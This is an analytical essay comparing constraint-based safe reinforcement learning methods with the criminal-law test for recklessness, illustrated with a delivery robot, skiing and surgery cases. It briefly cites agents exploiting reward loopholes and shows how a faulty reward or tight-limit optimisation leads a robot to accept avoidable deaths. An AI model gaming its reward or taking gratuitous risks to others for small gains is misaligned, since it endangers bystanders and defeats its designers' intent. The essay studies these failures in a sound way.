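Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 1 for the average cost per trip, and it is known that route A has no cost and that no trip can cost more than 400. Before there is any data, the robot must treat a new policy as if it cost 400 on every trip, so it takes route A on 399 trips out of 400. It uses the new policy more often as the data show that the policy costs less than 400 per trip.

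With probability at least 1 − ζ, every policy used in training and the policy returned at the end meet the thresholds. The shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes. Li and colleagues also give a second algorithm, which explores once under the same guarantee and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting of the rewards without further trials.

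The guarantee covers the combined policy before the random choice in step 4. If the new policy is chosen, the robot follows it for a whole episode, and the only limit on how dangerous that policy can be is the highest possible cost. In the example, a new policy that always killed someone would satisfy the budget, because the robot would use it on only one trip in 400.

A starting policy with little room below the threshold slows learning. Li and colleagues' bound on the shortfall contains the factor (d/slack)², where d is the highest possible cost and slack is the gap between the threshold and the known policy's cost. A robot that started from route B, with an expected cost of 0.8, would have a fifth of the slack it has with route A, so the factor would be 25 times as large.

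### Violations confined to an initial phase

Li and colleagues then assume less prior knowledge. If the learner knows a safe policy but not its costs, it runs that policy until it has measured the slack well enough. The number of episodes needed grows as (d/slack)², ignoring logarithmic factors, and no policy it runs exceeds a threshold at any point.

If the learner knows only that some safe policy exists, then by the two-button argument it may break the limits while looking for one. Its initial phase uses two algorithms. One puts more weight on whichever cost is furthest over its threshold or closest to it, and the other adjusts the policy to reduce the weighted cost. The phase ends when the accumulated measurements show enough slack for every cost. The learner then builds its safe policy by picking at random, with equal odds, one of the policies it has tried. From then on it proceeds as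 in the main version, and with high probability no later policy exceeds a threshold.

The total violation, counted as the excess of expected cost over the threshold and summed over all policies, is at most d times the length of the initial phase. It therefore stops growing, however long training continues. But the phase can be very long. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and n cost limits, the bound on its length grows as

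(H⁴ × S² × A + n × d²)/slack²

where slack is now the largest that any policy achieves. For a small problem with 20 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, one cost limit, a highest possible cost of 20 and a slack of 2, this comes to 2 billion episodes, before constants and logarithmic factors. The phase may end much sooner, but Li and colleagues ran no experiments that would show how long it takes. Their result shows that violations need not continue throughout training, and it is of little comfort to people who are near the robot during the initial phase.

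### Robust safe gradient flow

These results for finite problems do not apply to neural networks, which most practical agents use. Robust safe gradient flow aims to keep the second promise for networks by checking each change to the policy before making it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published by a Caltech team in November 2026, extends the method to limits on the probability of harm and to the biased estimates that standard training algorithms produce.

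Let V be the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit, so that V ≤ 0 means the policy is safe. Let ∇V be the gradient of V, which gives the direction in the network's parameters along which V rises fastest. An ordinary algorithm proposes a change g to the parameters that should increase reward. The method finds the change ξ that is closest to g and satisfies

α × V + ∇V · ξ + (β/2) × |ξ|² ≤ 0

and then adds k × ξ to the parameters. The designer chooses the positive numbers α, β and the step size k.

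The product ∇V · ξ estimates how fast V will change. V may rise by only a fraction of the remaining slack when it is negative, and must fall when it is positive. The last term adds a margin for large changes, where the estimate is less accurate. Suppose there is one parameter, α and β are 1, the gradient is 0.5 and the ordinary algorithm proposes a change of 1. If V is −0.1, the method allows a change of about 0.17. If V is 0.1, it moves the parameter about 0.28 in the opposite direction. When no change satisfies the condition, the method sets the reward objective aside and moves in the direction that lowers V fastest.

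The reason this keeps a policy safe takes two lines. If the gradient of V changes at a rate of at most M, then

V(new) ≤ V + k × ∇V · ξ + (M × k²/2) × |ξ|²
≤ (1 − αk) × V − (k/2) × (β − Mk) × |ξ|²

The second line uses the condition on ξ. If k is smaller than both 1/α and β/M, the final term can only lower V, so V(new) ≤ (1 − αk) × V. A safe policy therefore stays safe, and the amount by which an unsafe policy exceeds the limit shrinks with every update. This is the barrier-function condition again, applied to the network's parameters instead of the robot's position.

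### The bound on violations during training

A learning agent doesn't know V or its gradient and must estimate them from N trajectories per update. The Caltech team prove that, with high probability, the policy after t updates satisfies

V_t ≤ (1 − αk)^t × V_0 + [1 − (1 − αk)^t] × Δ

where V_0 is the excess of the initial policy and Δ is the error level

Δ = bias in V + ε + (bias in ∇V + ε)²/(2α(β − Mk))

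The biases are systematic errors in the estimates, and ε is the random error from using a limited number of trajectories. If the initial policy is safe, V never exceeds Δ during training. If it is unsafe, V decays towards Δ. A designer who wants no violations can tighten the limit by Δ.

The bound assumes that a permitted change exists at every update. The probability that the bound fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. Halving ε takes four times as many trajectories, and networks with more parameters also require more trajectories.

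### The humanoid and drone experiments

In the experiments, PPO proposed each change, and the method replaced a change only if that change failed the safety condition. The team trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between hover points. All training took place in simulation, where the team randomly varied conditions such as friction and outside disturbances. The team then ran the finished policies on the real robots without further training.

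| Task | Safety limits | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, weight supported by the feet | PPO |
| Squatting | base at least 0.4 m high | PPO, PPO with a safety penalty, CPO, a Lagrangian method |
| Crawling | base and head at most 0.2 m high | PPO |
| Drone flight | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | PPO with safety penalties |

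The researchers measured the share of simulated runs with at least one violation, over five training runs per method. In walking, the new method produced substantially fewer violations than PPO and eventually earned comparable reward. Unlike PPO, it learned to squat and crawl while respecting the height limit. In squatting, it also compared well with most of the other safe methods.

The drone's target moved every five seconds, and some of the obstacles flew towards it. The comparison method, PPO, lost points for coming too close to an obstacle, for being on course to do so within half a second and for colliding. It still achieved higher return by acting less safely, and heavier penalties made its training unstable. The new method kept the violation rate low throughout training and achieved a comparable return on the task. The researchers acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made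 PPO safer. On the real drone, the trained policy avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but this demonstration did not measure how often it fails.

Learning to squat took about 590 million decisions, or 137 days of robot time at 50 decisions per second. This helps explain why the team trained in simulation, where falls do no damage. The experiments therefore show that violations fell during simulated learning and that the results worked on hardware. They do not test whether a real robot could learn safely among people.

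### The gap between the theory and the experiments

The Caltech team say that their experiments did not meet some of the assumptions in the analysis, including those on the number of trajectories and the step size. They also have no tight estimate of the biases that PPO and the learned cost estimates introduce. In the crawling task, they lowered the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, a change that the analysis does not directly cover. They describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety that the robots achieved.

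The published settings show how loose the bound is. For the humanoid, α was 0.00002 and the step size 0.5, so the bound guarantees only that an initial excess will shrink by 0.001% per update, or about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run. The small α also multiplies the squared gradient error in Δ by at least 25,000. Discounting weakens the guarantee about thirtyfold, as calculated earlier, which turns the humanoid's tolerance of 10% into a bound of 300% on the violation probability. A bound above 100% rules nothing out, so the theorem does not explain the low violation rates.

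## The legal test for reckless risk-taking

For each of the limits described so far, the designer must choose a number, such as a budget or a tolerance. Criminal courts also have to separate acceptable risks to other people from unacceptable ones, but the usual test for recklessness contains no number. Its best-known American wording comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures to adopt. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability, which define the states of mind that make a person guilty.

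Earlier statutes and judges had used a confusing range of terms, including "malice aforethought", "felonious intent" and "guilty knowledge". The Code replaced them with purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

### The four elements

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Code, a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the conduct will cause a harmful result, or that some fact exists that makes the conduct criminal, such as that a buyer of alcohol is under age. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from the conduct expected of a law-abiding person in that situation, considering the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about.

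The definition has four elements:

- Conscious disregard: the person knows about the risk and goes ahead anyway.
- Substantial risk: the risk is serious enough to matter.
- Unjustifiable risk: the nature and purpose of the conduct do not warrant the risk.
- Gross deviation: the person falls far short of how a law-abiding person would behave. Lesser carelessness may lead to a civil claim for damages, but it is not a crime under this test.

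A person who is practically certain that the harm will happen acts knowingly, which is more culpable than acting recklessly. Negligence is less culpable than recklessness and applies to a person who should have noticed a substantial and unjustifiable risk but did not.

Defendants can consciously disregard a risk without agreeing that they were in the wrong. Simons (2003), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, reads the drafters' commentary as making it fairly clear that defendants must be aware that the risk is substantial, but not that it is unjustifiable. In his example, a speeding driver sees a pedestrian, thinks he can probably avoid hitting him, and decides that the risk is worth taking. A jury could readily find that this driver consciously disregarded a substantial risk. Johnson (2008), in *Mens Rea for Sexual Abuse*, adds that the jury judges the justification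 from the facts the defendant knew, but does not have to accept the defendant's moral values or mistaken estimates of the odds.

It is harder to classify people who know that there is some risk but believe it is tiny. Simons describes three cases that point in different directions:

- In New York, a man who claimed that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab the person harmlessly drove three knives and a hatchet into someone's chest. The victim died. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter, because he might not have perceived the risk.
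- In Arizona, a youth rode a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy car park, believing that he had the skill to avoid the cars. An appeal court found that he was not consciously aware of the risk of damaging one.
- In Texas, a woman challenged a man to see whether she could open a knife faster than he could draw a loaded gun, and she was killed. The court upheld his conviction for reckless manslaughter, apparently without regard to whether he thought the risk was minimal.

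As one solution, Simons considers deleting the word "substantial", so that knowingly taking any unjustifiable risk would be enough for recklessness. It is also unclear whether a machine can consciously disregard a risk.

### People v. Hall

In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court had to decide how likely a death must be before the risk of it counts as substantial. On 20 April 1997, the last day of the ski season, Nathan Hall finished his shift as a lift operator at Vail and skied down the mountain. He was a former racer whose high-school coach had taught him to ski safely and under control. An expert skier whom Hall passed estimated that Hall was going about three times as fast as the expert was. Hall was skiing straight down a steep slope, leaning back with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance, while the bumps threw him around.

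Hall flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope, with enough force to fracture the thickest part of Cobb's skull. Cobb died of the injury. Hall's blood alcohol was below the legal limit for driving, and a test for illegal drugs was negative.

Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter. At a preliminary hearing, they needed only enough evidence for a reasonable person to entertain the belief that he had committed the crime. The county court dismissed the charge because it did not think that skiing too fast for the conditions was dangerous enough. The district court upheld the dismissal because it held that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not", and Hall's skiing did not have a 50% chance of killing anyone.

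The Supreme Court rejected this threshold and reversed the decision. The district court had taken the threshold from two earlier Supreme Court opinions that used the words "likelihood" and "probability". The justices explained that they had meant only that the defendant must be aware of some chance of death, which could be below 50%.

### Likelihood, magnitude and purpose

The court rejected the threshold and held that whether a risk is substantial depends on both the likelihood and the magnitude of the harm. Limits on expected cost and CVaR also combine these two quantities. The court gave the example of a person who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is substantial because the harm is so great. The court thought that a fairly high probability of a very minor harm would probably not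 be a substantial risk.

The court did not set a minimum probability of death for a risk to count as substantial. A detective testified that he knew of only two other deaths from collisions between skiers on Vail mountain in eleven years, and the justices accepted that the risk Hall created was "probably slight". But they concluded that a reasonable person could find it substantial, because his speed and lack of control raised both the chance of a collision and the severity of the injuries it might cause.

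The estimated likelihood of harm depends on how one describes the conduct. The court would not rely on a general description that left out the features that made an act dangerous. Installing a heater carries little risk, but in a Connecticut case the installer had connected a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit and made several other mistakes, which created a substantial risk of a fatal fire. Skiing rarely kills bystanders, but skiing at high speed towards people below, without being able to stop, must do so more often, although nobody gave the court a figure.

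A substantial risk may still be justified. The court used an example from the drafters' commentary, in which a surgeon performs an operation that has a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The risk of death is more than four times that of the revolver, but the surgeon is not reckless, because the operation is the patient's only chance of survival. Hall's skiing served no direct interest except his own enjoyment, and the court held that a reasonable person could find that this did not justify the danger.

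Scholars disagree about whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" state one test or two. *Crime and Culpability* (2009) argues that substantiality is not independent of justifiability, while Simons finds support for both readings in the drafters' commentary. The comparison with risk limits uses the two-part reading because the Colorado court analysed the two questions separately and because this reading makes clear which question a given formula covers.

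Colorado's definition of recklessness does not mention a gross deviation. The court read that requirement into the words "substantial and unjustifiable" because the Model Penal Code and New York's code, which the Colorado legislature had used as models, both include it. To apply the requirement, the court started from a state law that requires skiers to avoid people below them. Breaking that law is not in itself a crime of recklessness. But Hall had skied out of control for a considerable distance, which a reasonable person could see as much worse than the brief loss of control that is normal in skiing.

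The court relied on Hall's training and his job at the resort as evidence that he consciously disregarded the risk. A jury can rarely observe what a defendant was thinking, so it may infer that he was aware of the risk from his experience, or from what a reasonable person with the same background would have realised. But if the jury concludes that the defendant was unaware of the risk, it cannot convict him of recklessness, however obvious the risk would have been to others.

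The court sent the case to trial without deciding whether Hall was guilty. At the preliminary stage it had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, whereas a jury would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The decision is therefore good authority in Colorado for what a jury must consider, but weak evidence of how much risk a jury would accept.

### Three Australian tests

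Australian jurisdictions disagree about how likely the harm must seem to the person who risks it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Definitions of recklessness* compares three tests:

| Test | What makes a person reckless | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | foreseeing that harm will probably occur, and going ahead | Victoria, for offences against the person |
| Possibility | foreseeing that harm might occur, and going ahead | New South Wales, if taking the risk was also unreasonable |
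| Substantial and unjustifiable risk | being aware of a substantial risk that it is unjustifiable to take | federal law, the Northern Territory and some offences in the Australian Capital Territory |

Under the probability test, a probable result is one that is likely to happen. Australian courts have held that this does not mean a chance above 50%, the threshold that the Colorado court rejected. One disadvantage the Commission lists is that jurors may still understand it that way. The test's main advantage is that it does not criminalize people who foresaw only a remote chance of injury.

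The possibility test, by contrast, could cover risks that society accepts, because someone who drives to work can foresee that an accident might happen. New South Wales avoids this problem by also requiring that taking the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances known to the person, but this makes the test more complicated.

The third test follows the Model Penal Code but omits the words "consciously disregards". The accused must have been aware of some risk, and the court then asks whether a reasonable observer would have considered that risk substantial. A person can therefore be reckless even if they thought the risk was minor. The New York man with the knives would lose that defence if he was aware of any risk. There is little case law on how to decide whether taking a risk was justifiable, though the Commission expects courts to ask what an ordinary, reasonable person would think.

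The committee that drafted this test thought the words "substantial" and "unjustifiable" did not call for a mathematical or statistical calculation. The threshold varies with the context, because a person may take less risk when there is less justification for it.

The differences matter most when death is unlikely. Suppose a human courier takes the delivery robot's route C to save time, knowing that it has a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Under the probability test, the courier is probably not reckless as to death, because death is not likely. Under the possibility test, the courier foresaw that someone might die, so the case would depend on whether taking the risk was reasonable. Under the third test, a court would have to decide whether a 0.5% chance of death is substantial and whether a faster delivery justifies it. The reasoning in *Hall* suggests that a court could find the courier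 reckless.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission recommended that Victoria keep the probability test. After 15 consultations and 21 submissions, it concluded in its 2024 report that there was no compelling case for reform. According to the Commission's *Recklessness laws should not change*, most of the people it consulted supported the existing test. The Judicial College of Victoria reports that the Commission considered a possibility test too broad and was concerned that other changes could create complexity and inconsistency and unfairly affect young people and First Nations people.

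### A proposal for a fixed threshold

Johnson argues that legislatures should set a single probability threshold for one type of crime, the sexual abuse of minors, when the defendant claims not to have known the minor's age. Many American courts convict in such cases regardless of what the defendant knew. Critics want the prosecution to prove recklessness or negligence instead, but Johnson thinks juries are likely to decide wrongly under either test.

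He begins by writing the test for an unjustifiable risk as a formula:

P × G > U

P is the probability of the harm, G is its gravity and U is the social utility of the conduct. Johnson adapts the formula from a 1947 civil case in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an injury multiplied by its size. Some scholars of civil negligence favor standards based on people's rights over this kind of balancing. Johnson replies that the Code's drafters chose balancing when they used the word "unjustifiable" and told jurors to consider the purpose of the conduct.

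Dividing both sides by G gives P > U/G. If gravity and utility are about the same in every case, U/G is a fixed threshold probability that a legislature can calculate once. For example, if G is ten times U, the threshold is 10%. The jury would then decide only whether the defendant was aware, or should have been aware, of a probability above the threshold. Johnson uses 10% only as an illustration and would not give jurors a number. Instead, the judge would tell them to ask whether there was a "realistic possibility" that the other person was under age.

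His first reason is that the harm sexual abuse causes is less obvious to jurors than a physical injury, and trial rules largely keep out general testimony about it, whereas a legislature can hear from experts. His second is prejudice. A defendant who claims a mistake about age can often introduce evidence of the victim's sexual history, and jurors may conclude that such a victim has suffered little harm. Judges have reasoned this way too, and in a 1993 Maryland case a dissenting judge quoted at length from a 1923 Missouri opinion that blamed a 14-year-old girl for the defendants' conduct.

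Johnson also points out that the law already contains fixed thresholds. To act knowingly, a person must be aware that the result is practically certain, whatever the harm or the benefit. Someone who claims self-defence must believe that force is necessary, which Johnson interprets as a probability above 50%. Outside criminal law, the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required regulators to take further action if the most exposed person still faced an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. Legislatures can therefore set thresholds, but most of these examples are stated in words, not numbers. Simons notes that the Code does not specify what practical certainty means, and asks whether 80% would be enough.

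Johnson's proposal faces several objections. Some scholars argue that juries are better than legislatures at deciding who deserves blame, and that vaguer criminal laws can better serve justice and racial equality. Johnson concedes that jurors' views of how serious the harm is would still have some influence under his proposal, because they must decide how carefully a defendant who did not notice the risk should have checked. He also claims that a fixed threshold would tell people precisely how much risk they may take. That is hard to reconcile with his preference for the phrase "realistic possibility", which different jurors could take to mean quite different probabilities.

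Johnson does not extend the proposal to homicide, because people can cause death through many kinds of conduct with very different benefits. In the court's two examples, any threshold low enough to cover the person with the revolver, who creates a 17% risk of death, would also cover the surgeon, who creates a 75% risk. A legislature could make an exception for surgery, but it would then have to anticipate every other activity that might justify a risk of death.

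## Whether a benefit can justify more risk

No single probability threshold separates the surgeon from the person with the revolver, because the surgeon runs the larger risk and has the better reason. The limits used in reinforcement learning have the same difficulty, as a short argument shows:

1. Expected cost, the probability of a violation and CVaR depend only on how likely each amount of harm is. Reward plays no part in them.
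2. If two actions carry the same risk of harm, a limit therefore permits both or forbids both.
3. Under the legal test, one of two equally risky actions can be lawful and the other reckless, because only one has a purpose that warrants the risk.
4. Whatever number the designer chooses, the limit disagrees with the legal test about one of the two actions.

A risk limit differs from the legal test for recklessness in two ways. It permits substantial risks below the limit even when they serve no adequate purpose, and it forbids risks above the limit even when they are justified. Lowering the limit forbids more unjustified risks but also more justified ones.

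The agent chooses whichever permitted policy has the highest reward, however small the gain. Under the 1% chance constraint, the delivery robot takes route C, with a reward of 10, over route D, with a reward of 7. It would still take C if D's reward were 9.99. It would then kill someone about once in 200 trips. For each death it would earn 2 extra units of reward, a third of what it earns from one delivery by route A.

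The law also requires no justification for a risk too slight to be substantial. For a substantial risk, the Colorado Supreme Court weighs the purpose of the conduct against how substantial the risk is, so a greater risk needs a better reason.

### Four test cases

The table applies the three limits to four choices. The last column assumes that the person making each choice knew the odds. Its entries are inferences from the reasoning in *Hall*, except the one for surgery, which comes from the Model Penal Code's drafters.

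| Choice | Expected cost (limit 1) | Probability of a cost above 10 (limit 1%) | CVaR (limit 10) | Likely legal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a parcel by route C | 2 | 0.5% | 200 | unjustified |
| Sending a defibrillator by route B | 0.8 | 4% | 20 | justified |
| Firing a thousand-chamber revolver at someone for fun | 0.4 | 0.1% | 40 | unjustified |
| Operating on a dying patient | 300 | 75% | 400 | justified |

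The chance constraint allows the robot to risk a death to deliver the parcel, even though routes A and D would deliver it without endangering anyone's life. Hall's enjoyment of skiing was a poor reason to risk killing someone, and higher pay for a delivery seems hardly a better one.

Suppose a patient will die unless the robot delivers a defibrillator quickly, and only route B is fast enough. Taking B carries a 4% chance of breaking a bystander's leg, so the chance constraint forbids the trip, however large the reward. If every trip were an emergency like this and the robot could randomise its choice of route, it would take B on a quarter of its calls, which lowers the violation probability to 1%, and arrive too late on the other three quarters.

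The revolver has one bullet and a thousand chambers, so it meets both the chance constraint and the limit on expected cost. The CVaR limit forbids it, but would allow a revolver with 4,000 chambers. No court in these sources has decided how small a pointless risk of death must be before it stops being substantial. But the Colorado court quoted a Utah opinion that a risk of death is "always serious" and that just some likelihood of death might be enough for most people to consider the risk substantial.

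The surgeon's patient will certainly die without the operation, so both choices break every limit and no feasible policy exists. The usual recovery rule in this case is to ignore reward and reduce the violation, as CPO and Canary (Tangri and Calliess) do during training. If the surgeon applies this rule to the single decision, she operates, because a 75% chance of death is a smaller violation than certain death. The legal test also permits the operation, but because the chance of saving the patient justifies the risk.

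The two reasons can lead to different decisions. Suppose another patient is in severe pain and has a 2% chance of dying without surgery. An operation would end the pain but has a 3% chance of killing her. Both risks exceed a 1% limit, so the recovery rule leaves her in pain. A surgeon who operated with her agreement would probably not be reckless.

The match also depends on how the designer counts harm. If the cost includes only deaths that the surgeon causes, leaving the patient untreated adds no cost, and the limit forbids the operation. A designer could get the defibrillator delivered by counting the patient's death as a cost whenever the robot arrives late. Every route would then break the limit, and under the recovery rule the robot would take B, the least harmful route. But the designer would have to decide in advance which failures to help count as harm in the cost function, and that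 decision would largely determine which risks count as justified.

A CVaR limit of 30 would happen to match the legal view in all four cases. The match occurs because the unjustified risks in this set are risks of death, while the defibrillator trip endangers only a bystander's leg. If the robot carries an ordinary parcel by route B, the CVaR is still 20, so the limit allows the robot to break a bystander's leg once in 25 trips to earn 1 more unit than on route D.

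### The price of harm as a value judgement

The multiplier λ converts harm into reward, so it might seem to supply the missing justification. At a budget of 1, λ is 5/3, so a death, which has a cost of 400, equals about 667 units of reward, or about 111 deliveries by route A. The robot prefers a riskier route when the extra reward exceeds λ times the extra expected cost. This comparison resembles Johnson's formula for an unjustifiable risk, which weighs the probability and gravity of harm against the usefulness of the conduct.

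The two approaches set their weights differently. In Johnson's version, a legislature or a jury judges how grave the harm is and how useful the conduct is. A Lagrangian method adjusts λ in response to constraint violations, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, and nobody has to justify the value it settles on.

Small changes to the example move the price in ways that have nothing to do with the value of a life:

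| Situation | λ | Price of a death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original routes, budget 1 | 1.67 | 667 | 1 in 1,200 trips |
| Budget cut to 0.5 | 2.5 | 1,000 | none |
| Route C pays 10.5 instead of 10 | 2.08 | 833 | 1 in 1,200 trips |
| A new harmless route pays 8 | 1 | 400 | 1 in 400 trips |

Adding the harmless route triples the number of deaths. The new route earns as much reward as route B without breaking any legs, so the robot stops using B. This frees most of the budget, which the robot uses to take route C on half its trips instead of a sixth. The expected cost is 1 in both cases, so a designer who looks only at the budget will see no difference.

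*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) presents a method for training robots to succeed at their task while keeping costs low. It describes the final multiplier as exactly the desired trade-off between reward and cost. This is true in the sense that the agent meets the bound its designer chose, but the designer didn't necessarily want that exchange rate, which may be unknown until training ends. The rate is useful as a check. A designer who finds that it equates one death with 111 deliveries can ask whether anyone would accept that trade-off, and tighten the bound if not.

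### The case for leaving benefits out

Defenders of hard limits can reply that the designer justifies the risk when choosing the limit. A company might decide that deliveries are worth a certain amount of danger, set the limit there and have the agent obey it. Road safety already works partly this way. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an urban speed limit is an implicit trade-off between acceptable risk and the flow of traffic. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) proposes setting the acceptable risk of a self-driving car by comparing risks with benefits, as regulators do when they register medicines. It makes a first estimate of that risk by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport.

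The reply is convincing for a machine that does one job with a fairly constant benefit, but less so for a robot that carries parcels on some trips and defibrillators on others. The comparison with medicines suggests why, since patients accept side effects from a cancer drug that they wouldn't accept from a headache pill. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, makes a parallel point about severity: a 0.5% risk of a death is much more serious than a 0.5% risk of a broken window, so no single level of risk can define reasonable behaviour. He concludes that it is in many ways harder to stop an algorithm from being reckless than from intending harm, because the programmer needs a ranking of harms and an outside standard that may change.

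Even a well-chosen limit justifies only the general level of risk. If a company accepts a 1% chance of a violation because deliveries are useful, that reason doesn't justify taking route C when route D would suffice.

Another question is who should decide whether a benefit justifies a risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) states that the vehicle's designer is currently mainly responsible for balancing safety against travel efficiency, and argues that the vehicle should take account of the risk as each road user sees it. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) write that a software agent acting on someone's behalf can copy its user's attitude to risk, or its developer can set or constrain the agent's attitude. They warn that an agent matched to a reckless user may be dangerous and may leave nobody accountable for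 the harm. Developer control seems preferable when bystanders are in danger, because a user's willingness to take risks does not justify endangering other people.

A better argument for leaving benefits out is that the reward may be wrong. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that agents often learn to exploit loopholes and errors in their rewards. Suppose a software fault adds a zero to the reward for route C, making it 100. Under an expected-cost budget of 1, the robot switches to taking A on half its trips and C on the rest. Deaths rise from one in 1,200 trips to one in 400, but expected cost stays at 1. Without a limit, a large enough error in the reward could outweigh any amount of harm.

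A jury can reject a defendant's inflated view of what the conduct was worth. An agent that compares harm with its own reward has no such outside check, so there is good reason to limit harm regardless of reward. But the limit does not justify gratuitous risks below it, and it protects people only if the designer has measured the harm correctly.

The following changes make the formula account for benefits or needless risks again. To test them, suppose that delivering a defibrillator in time earns a reward of 1,000 and delivering it late earns nothing. The fun of firing the revolver earns 1. The surgeon earns no reward either way, and the patient's death has a cost of 400 whatever causes it.

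### A fixed penalty

The simplest fix is to return to the fixed penalty, which subtracts w points from the reward for every unit of cost. With w = 3, the robot sends an ordinary parcel by route A. Sending a defibrillator by route B scores 997.6, compared with at most 0 if it arrives late. Firing the revolver scores −0.2, which is worse than the 0 for leaving it alone. Operating scores −900, which is better than the −1,200 for letting the patient die. In all four cases, the choice with the higher score matches the legal view.

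The earlier objection to penalties was that designers can't tell which w will produce the level of harm they want. That matters less if w is meant to reflect how much weight harm deserves, because the designer then has to justify that weight rather than achieve a particular level of harm. But Tangri and Calliess, as well as Li and colleagues, point out that the resulting agent may still be unsafe.

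A Google patent from 2015 shows what a published set of prices looks like. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), a paper on the ethics of automated vehicles, reproduces part of its table. The car is behind a stopped truck that blocks its view of a traffic signal, and it has to decide whether to move. The patent multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability:

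| Event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left-hand lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

In this example, spoiling the turn counts ten times as much as the two collision risks together. A critic can see that one collision with an oncoming vehicle counts as much as 400 spoiled turns, and can dispute that weighting. Ramirez and colleagues preferred limits because people can check whether total harm stays within a limit. A penalty instead sets how much harm a given benefit is worth, which is closer to the legal question of justification.

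The formula's main weakness is that a large enough reward can justify anything. With w = 3, the penalty for a death is 1,200 units, equal to the value of 200 deliveries by route A. If the only way for a van to deliver 201 such parcels were certain to kill someone, the formula would still favour sending it. In law, the person who sent it would have killed knowingly. The formula also treats all rewards as interchangeable. It would let someone fire a revolver with 10,000 chambers for fun, because the expected penalty is 0.12 and the fun is worth 1. The designer can prevent this by giving no reward for fun, but only by anticipating the problem. If a fault raises the reward for route C to 100, the robot takes C on every trip.

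### A cap with a penalty below it

A designer can limit the damage from a faulty or very large reward by combining the penalty with a hard limit:

maximise E[R] − w × E[C] subject to P(C > ℓ) ≤ δ

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner for self-driving cars along these lines. It doesn't learn by reinforcement but computes a new path at every time step:

1. It generates many candidate paths. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.
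2. It sorts the paths into levels of validity. A path whose risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, R_max, is available only if no better level contains a path.
3. It scores the valid paths on a weighted sum of risk, travel time and comfort. If no path is valid, it scores them on risk alone.
4. It follows the path with the lowest total cost until the next time step, then plans again.

In one example, overtaking two cyclists would exceed R_max, so the car stays behind them. If every path exceeds R_max, the car chooses among them by risk alone, much as the recovery rule does for the surgeon. Below R_max, the car still chooses the less risky of two otherwise equal paths, which a plain limit does not ensure.

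The estimate of harm depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. It leaves out age, gender and damage to property. Besides the average risk, the risk score includes terms for unequal risks and for the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability, and it gives less weight to people responsible for the danger.

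Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish planner, which protected only its own car, and one that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users across 2,000 simulated scenarios. Their planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at considerably less risk than the selfish planner did, with similar risk to its own car. Pedestrians and cyclists also suffered less harm in the simulated accidents, but total harm to other road users was about the same under both planners. There were few accidents to compare, and the other traffic didn't react to the car. In the 2023 paper on maximum acceptable risk, lower thresholds reduced risk in a simulation of 2,000 scenarios.

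These results show that a planner can apply a cap and a penalty together. They can't show which cap is justified, because Geisslinger and colleagues left R_max and the weights to be set by consensus among road users and gave every principle equal weight in their tests.

With δ = 1% and w = 3, a robot subject to both the cap and the penalty sends the parcel by route A, leaves the revolver alone and operates on the patient. It still cannot make the defibrillator trip, because it has harmless routes available and the recovery rule never applies. If the reward for C is mistakenly raised to 100, the robot takes C, but no error in the reward can push the violation probability above 1%. Together, the cap and penalty remove much of the gratuitous risk but still forbid justified risks above the cap.

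### A tolerance that rises with the benefit

To allow the defibrillator trip, the designer can let the tolerance grow with what the agent stands to achieve. One version compares each option with the safest one available and permits it only if

extra probability of a violation ≤ g × extra reward

Let g = 0.01% per unit of reward. Routes A and D are the safest for the parcel because they cause no violations, and the other routes are compared with D because its reward is higher than A's. Route C's reward is 3 higher than D's, so it may add at most 0.03% risk, but it adds 0.5%. Route B also adds too much risk, so the robot takes D. For the defibrillator, B's reward is 1,000 higher than the reward for arriving late, so B may add up to 10% risk, and its 4% is acceptable. The fun of firing the revolver justifies 0.01% risk, a tenth of the actual risk. The operation needs no allowance because it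 is safer than letting the patient die, which would add 25% risk for no reward.

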